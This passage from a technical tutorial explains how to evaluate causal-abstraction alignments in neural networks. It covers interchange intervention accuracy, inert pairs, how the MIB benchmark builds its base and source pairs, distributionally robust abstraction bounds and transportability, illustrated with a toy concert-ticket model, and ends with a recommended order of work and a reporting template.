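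| only pairs on which "valid" and "not expired" predict different answers | 0% |
| wrong-day share of invalid tickets raised from 0% to 100% | falls from 100% to 74.4% |
| worst group of pairs | 0% |

**Inputs as they occur in use.** When bases and sources are drawn independently from this crowd, the score is 86.4%, which is the right figure for someone who wants to know how often the description holds for the crowd. But internal states are not swapped in real use, so the researcher has to choose how to pair inputs even when the population is real. If each source instead has a ticket of the opposite validity to its base, the score is 60% on the same bases. Real frequencies also hide rare failures, as happened with the single crimson card.

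A balanced design makes valid and invalid tickets equally common, which gives more examples of the rarer value. The resulting score of 75% doesn't describe any real crowd, but the scores for each group of pairs are still useful because readers can weight them by the frequencies in their own crowd. Balancing one variable doesn't balance the others, and here 80% of the inputs are still adults.

One option is to test on **pairs where rival accounts disagree**. The "valid" and "not expired" accounts make the same prediction for 86.4% of the natural pairs. On the rest, one scores 0% and the other 100%, so a few dozen such pairs would settle which is better. The three-way swaps in the binding experiments work the same way. This method requires someone to think of the rival account first. If nobody thinks of wrong-day tickets, the test may not include any.

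Testing on a graded family of shifts shows how quickly a description fails. The score is 97.2% when a tenth of the invalid tickets are for the wrong day and 86.4% when half are. But a flat curve can mislead if the range is too short. In the two-scale network, when the base has a second-pair gap of 1, every swap succeeds up to a first-pair gap of 199 in the source and fails beyond it, so a test that stopped at 150 would miss the failure.

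An evaluation can report the worst score over a stated set of distributions, such as all mixtures of the groups of pairs. The score on a mixture is a weighted average of the group scores, so no mixture can score below the worst group. In the worst group here, the base has an adult with a valid ticket, the source has a wrong-day ticket, and every swap fails.

This guarantee depends on how the researcher draws the groups. Broad groups hide failures, while a group consisting of a single failing pair always scores 0%. Using small groups also requires many swaps in total. For example, ten kinds of input give 100 combinations of base kind and source kind. Estimating every group's score to within 5 points, with 95% confidence for all of them together, takes 1,659 swaps per group, or about 166,000 in all.

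### Inert pairs

Now suppose the swapped part has nothing to do with tickets, so swapping it never changes the answer. The answer should change only if the base's visitor is an adult (80%) and exactly one of the two tickets is valid (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%), which happens in 0.8 × 0.32 = 25.6% of pairs. The other 74.4% are inert, and this useless alignment gets all of them right, so its IIA is 74.4%.

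A reported score of 90% therefore means much less than it seems to. If every inert pair succeeds, all the failures fall on the 25.6% of pairs that should change, and

score on pairs that should change = 1 − (1 − IIA) / share of pairs that should change = 1 − 0.10/0.256 = about 61%.

If some inert pairs also fail, the other pairs account for fewer of the failures, so 61% is a lower limit. For the alignment that carries only expiry, the formula gives about 47%, but the true figure is 50% because 1.1% of the inert pairs fail.

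The inert pairs should still be kept, because they reveal swaps that transfer more than they should. If a swap replaces the model's whole answer, including whether the visitor is an adult, it succeeds on most of the pairs where the answer should change, but it also changes answers that should stay the same.

| What the swap carries | Inert pairs | Pairs that should change | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
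| nothing relevant | 100% | 0% | 74.4% |
| the whole answer | 69.0% | 90.0% | 74.4% |
| whether the ticket has expired | 98.9% | 50.0% | 86.4% |
| whether the ticket is valid | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two alignments have the same overall score but opposite faults. Scoring each kind of pair separately distinguishes them, while scoring only one kind would make one of them look good.

Making each condition true half the time doesn't reduce the inert share, since only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs should then change. Using only adult visitors in the bases, with valid and invalid tickets equally common, raises this share to 50%. But it removes the bases with minors, which most often expose a swap of the whole answer. A researcher can include both kinds of base, as long as the report gives their scores separately.

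Inert pairs also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A sample of 4,612 swaps estimates the overall score to within 2 points, but only about 1,180 of those swaps should change the answer, and the margin of error on those is 4 points.

### How a benchmark builds its pairs

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, pairs each base input with a fixed list of source inputs so that all methods face the same swaps. The list is fixed because the source input largely defines the task. In the "Mary and John" task, a source that replaces one of the names with a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it prefers Mary to John.

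The multiple-choice task shows how the choice of source separates rival variables. The base asks for the colour of salmon meat, with the options A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink. The model might represent the position of the right option (fourth) or its letter (D). The benchmark uses sources that move the right option, change the letters, or do both:

| What the source changes | Source's answer | Prediction if the swap carries position | Prediction if the swap carries the letter |
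|---|---|---|---|
| position | C, third | C | C |
| letters | L, fourth | D | L |
| both | F, third | C | F |

Moving the option can't separate the two accounts. Changing only the letters does, but the position account then predicts the base's own answer. Changing both also separates them, and each account predicts a new answer. *MIB* averages over the three kinds of pair, so with equal weights a swap that changes nothing would score a third for position. DAS scored much higher, 91% to 100% at the best layer in three models.

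However, filtering out wrong answers tends to remove the most informative sources, because the benchmark keeps an example only if the model answers the base and every source used correctly. The small Gemma model answered all the original questions correctly, but only 74% of the versions with both changes. A small Qwen model went from 100% to 60%. The public test set for this task has 50 questions, so at most about 30 would remain for the Qwen model, which gives a sampling margin of 25 points either way.

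### Carrying the one

In the addition task, the variable is whether the ones digits produce a carry. Half of the sources are random sums, for which the swap should change the answer only about half the time. The other half have a different carry but the same tens digits in both numbers, so the swap should always change the answer. A swap that did nothing would score about 25% on the mixture.

On carry-only sources, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model seemed to hold the carry at the last token in its middle layers. On random sources, the same method failed completely. *MIB* suggests that the state held the tens digit of the answer, which can't be distinguished from the carry using carry-only sources.

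One of its pairs shows why. The base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the source is 11 + 71 = 82. Removing the carry from the base should give 82, but so does copying the source's tens digit into the base's answer. For the earlier pair of 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, the two predictions differ, at 32 and 72.

A site that held everything in the answer except the ones digit would score 100% on the carry-only pairs. On random pairs it would succeed only when the tens digits happen to add up to the same number, which is about 7% of the time, so its average would be about 53%. The best layer for DAS in the Llama model scored 65%, not much higher. Removing inert pairs therefore isn't enough to make a test informative, and a tidy set of pairs can introduce a correlation that random pairs don't have.

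### Balancing and holding out

In *MIB*'s questions about cities, half of the bases are about the attribute being swapped and half are about another one, so about half of the pairs are inert by design. The best DAS scores in the small Gemma model were 85% for continent, 70% for language and 67% for country. If exactly half of the pairs are inert, the scores on the other half could be as low as 70%, 40% and 34%. Reporting scores separately for the inert pairs and the rest would show whether they are that low.

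The benchmark also has a private test set that users can't see. They submit an alignment, and the benchmark's servers run the swaps. In the "Mary and John" task, the training, validation, public and private sets use separate names, objects, places and sentence templates, so the private score tests whether an alignment works for new words. The paper describes such a separation only for this task. It reports private-set results for circuits but not for variables, and these are mostly close to the public results.

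Careful pairing seems to matter less for training an alignment than for testing it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* shuffled which source went with which base in the training data. The final score fell by 1.34 points when the training target was the known correct answer after each swap, and by only 0.07 points when the target was the studied model's own reading. Training without the filter for wrong answers lowered the score by 0.9 points on the small Gemma model. These are all differences in a test score, so they are weak evidence about whether the test pairs could be shuffled too.

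### A guarantee for nearby populations

So far, every test has used inputs that the researcher can list. Probability alone can't rule out failures on inputs outside the support of the test distribution, so any guarantee about those inputs depends on assuming that the network behaves similarly on inputs close to the tested ones.

Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) make this assumption precise in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*. In their setting, each variable in a causal model is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, and an "environment" is a distribution of the noise terms. Earlier definitions require the abstraction to hold either in one fixed environment or in all possible ones. Felekis et al. require it to hold in every environment in a stated set.

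The set contains every environment within a distance ε of the observed one. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Moving 1% of the probability by 1000 costs √(0.01 × 1000²) = 100, the same as moving all of it by 100. A radius of 100 therefore allows both a few extreme inputs and a moderate change to every input. The method, DiRoCA, then looks for

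the map T that minimizes the largest average error over all environments within ε,

where T is a matrix that translates low-level states into high-level ones. The error is an average over interventions and a worst case over environments. With ε = 0 the method trusts the observed environment, and as ε grows, the requirement approaches an abstraction that holds in every environment.

The guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. Let m be the measured misalignment between the two models for one intervention, and let r_low and r_high be the total shifts allowed in the low-level and high-level data. T can stretch a low-level shift by at most a factor s. Then

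worst-case error ≤ the average over interventions of (r_high + m + s × r_low)².

For example, if m is 1, both shifts are 0.5 and s is 2, the bound is 2.5² = 6.25, compared with a measured error of 1.

A second theorem gives the radius ε needed for the set to contain the true environment with a chosen probability, assuming extreme values are rare enough. This radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of variables in the larger model. With six variables, halving the radius takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many samples. With the 4,096 numbers in a typical residual stream, it would take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ times as many, far more than anyone could collect.

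Felekis and colleagues tested the method on a three-variable model, a lung cancer simulation with six variables reduced to three, battery manufacturing data, and coloured images of digits. They mixed noise into the test data by degrees. In the linear simulations, a version with ε = 0 did slightly better on nearly clean data and worse as the noise grew. With the noise at full strength, the errors were:

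| Method | Battery data | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 320 ± 148 | 22,201 ± 1,493 |
| radius from the theorem | 297 ± 168 | 215 ± 9 |
| best radius | 268 ± 142 | 48 ± 1 |

The gain on the digits is very large, but on the battery data it is small compared with the spread. The last row also uses whichever radius did best in each setting, which someone facing an unknown shift couldn't do. The theorem's radius can even increase the error. When the researchers deliberately mismatched some interventions in the lung cancer simulation, the error was 459 with that radius and 306 with none. So the choice of the set of environments matters as much here as the choice of test inputs did before.

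The method assumes a linear map, a known correspondence between interventions, and known causal graphs. Sample size is a much bigger obstacle for language models than these assumptions, because a network's wiring is known and DAS is already linear. It is also unclear what a small distance between two prompts should mean. Slightly changing the numbers that encode a prompt soon produces inputs that don't correspond to any text, while changing "valid" to "invalid" changes the right answer. For now, the worst group's score is the more practical guarantee.

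### Carrying a result to another population

Medicine has an older version of this problem. Researchers who measure the effect of a respiratory therapy in city hospitals may want to know whether the result applies to a rural region with older patients and different air. Causal inference researchers call this the problem of transportability. The standard theory assumes that both populations share a causal graph and that we know which mechanisms differ. Given experiments from the city and observational data from the region, it either gives a formula for the rural effect or shows that no such formula exists.

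This doesn't help when no formula exists, for instance because unmeasured income affects both who gets the therapy and who recovers, or when nobody has collected rural data yet. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) treats the two populations as two causal models at the same level of detail. It looks for a single map that turns the city's results under every intervention into the region's. The map doesn't change any variable whose mechanism is the same in both places.

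If an exact map exists, every causal question carries over at once. If none does, the best approximate map still gives an interval:

rural value = value carried over from the city, plus or minus L × δ.

L is the most that the answer can change per unit of distance between two distributions, and it is 1 for an average. δ is the sum of the mismatch introduced by the map and the effects of the changes in mechanism and environment that we allow. If the city estimate is a 12-point improvement and L × δ is 5, the rural effect lies between 7 and 17 points, provided that the rural region differs from the city only by changes we allow. Without rural data, the width of this interval depends on which changes the researcher allows, so a narrow interval may just reflect an assumption that the two places differ little.

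The certificates cover linear models with additive noise. In tests on synthetic models and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value once the allowed shift was as large as the real one. The general version's intervals were sometimes too wide to be useful. A sharper version, which requires the researcher to state the direction of the shift beforehand, gave intervals several times narrower where both versions were informative.

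A new group of users changes a neural network's inputs but not its mechanisms, which is the easier case. Fine-tuning changes the weights, usually in many layers, so it would count as a change in mechanism nearly everywhere. But the interval wouldn't apply to IIA in either case, because the share of matching answers has no finite L. In the same/different network, for example, a change of 0.01 in the output can flip the answer. The method could in principle bound an average output if someone extended it to non-linear networks.

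### An order of work

None of the five distributions is enough by itself, but a researcher can combine them if the steps come in the right order:

1. Write down the claim: the behaviour, the population, the values of the variable and the finer states that each value merges.
2. List rival variables and construct pairs on which they predict different answers.
3. Fix the pairing rule and the part of the state to swap. Before training anything, calculate the inert share and the scores of two simple baselines, one that changes nothing and one that replaces the whole state.
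4. Sort the inputs into kinds, and form groups from combinations of base kind and source kind. Choose enough swaps for the smallest group.
5. Set some kinds aside, such as new names, phrasings or lengths, before learning the alignment.
6. Learn the alignment, then run the test on fresh pairs. Compute the score for each group and weight the groups by the population in the claim.
7. Increase the shifts step by step until the score falls or the range covers the whole claim.
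8. If a group fails, narrow the claim or change the variable, and test the new claim on new pairs.

The last step needs new pairs because dropping the groups that failed guarantees a better score on the old ones.

The report can then be short. For the concert model, with an alignment trained only on valid and expired tickets, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| population | questions from door staff; 80% valid, 10% expired and 10% wrong-day tickets; 80% adults |
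| pairing rule | base and source drawn independently; the whole aligned part replaced |
| filtering | none needed, since the model answers every question correctly |
| inert share | 74.4%, which is also the score of a swap that changes nothing |
| score per group | 86.4% overall; 98.9% on inert pairs; 50% on pairs that should change |
| worst group | 0%, for adults with a valid ticket in the base and a wrong-day ticket in the source |
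| held-out shifts | wrong-day tickets, absent from training; as their share of invalid tickets rises from 0% to 100%, the score falls from 100% to 74.4% |
| uncertainty | 4,612 independent swaps; 2 points either way overall, 4 points on pairs that should change |

If the model made mistakes, the filtering entry would give the share of pairs removed and the score with those pairs included. The researcher can also see from the worst-group entry that the next variable to try is whether the ticket has expired.
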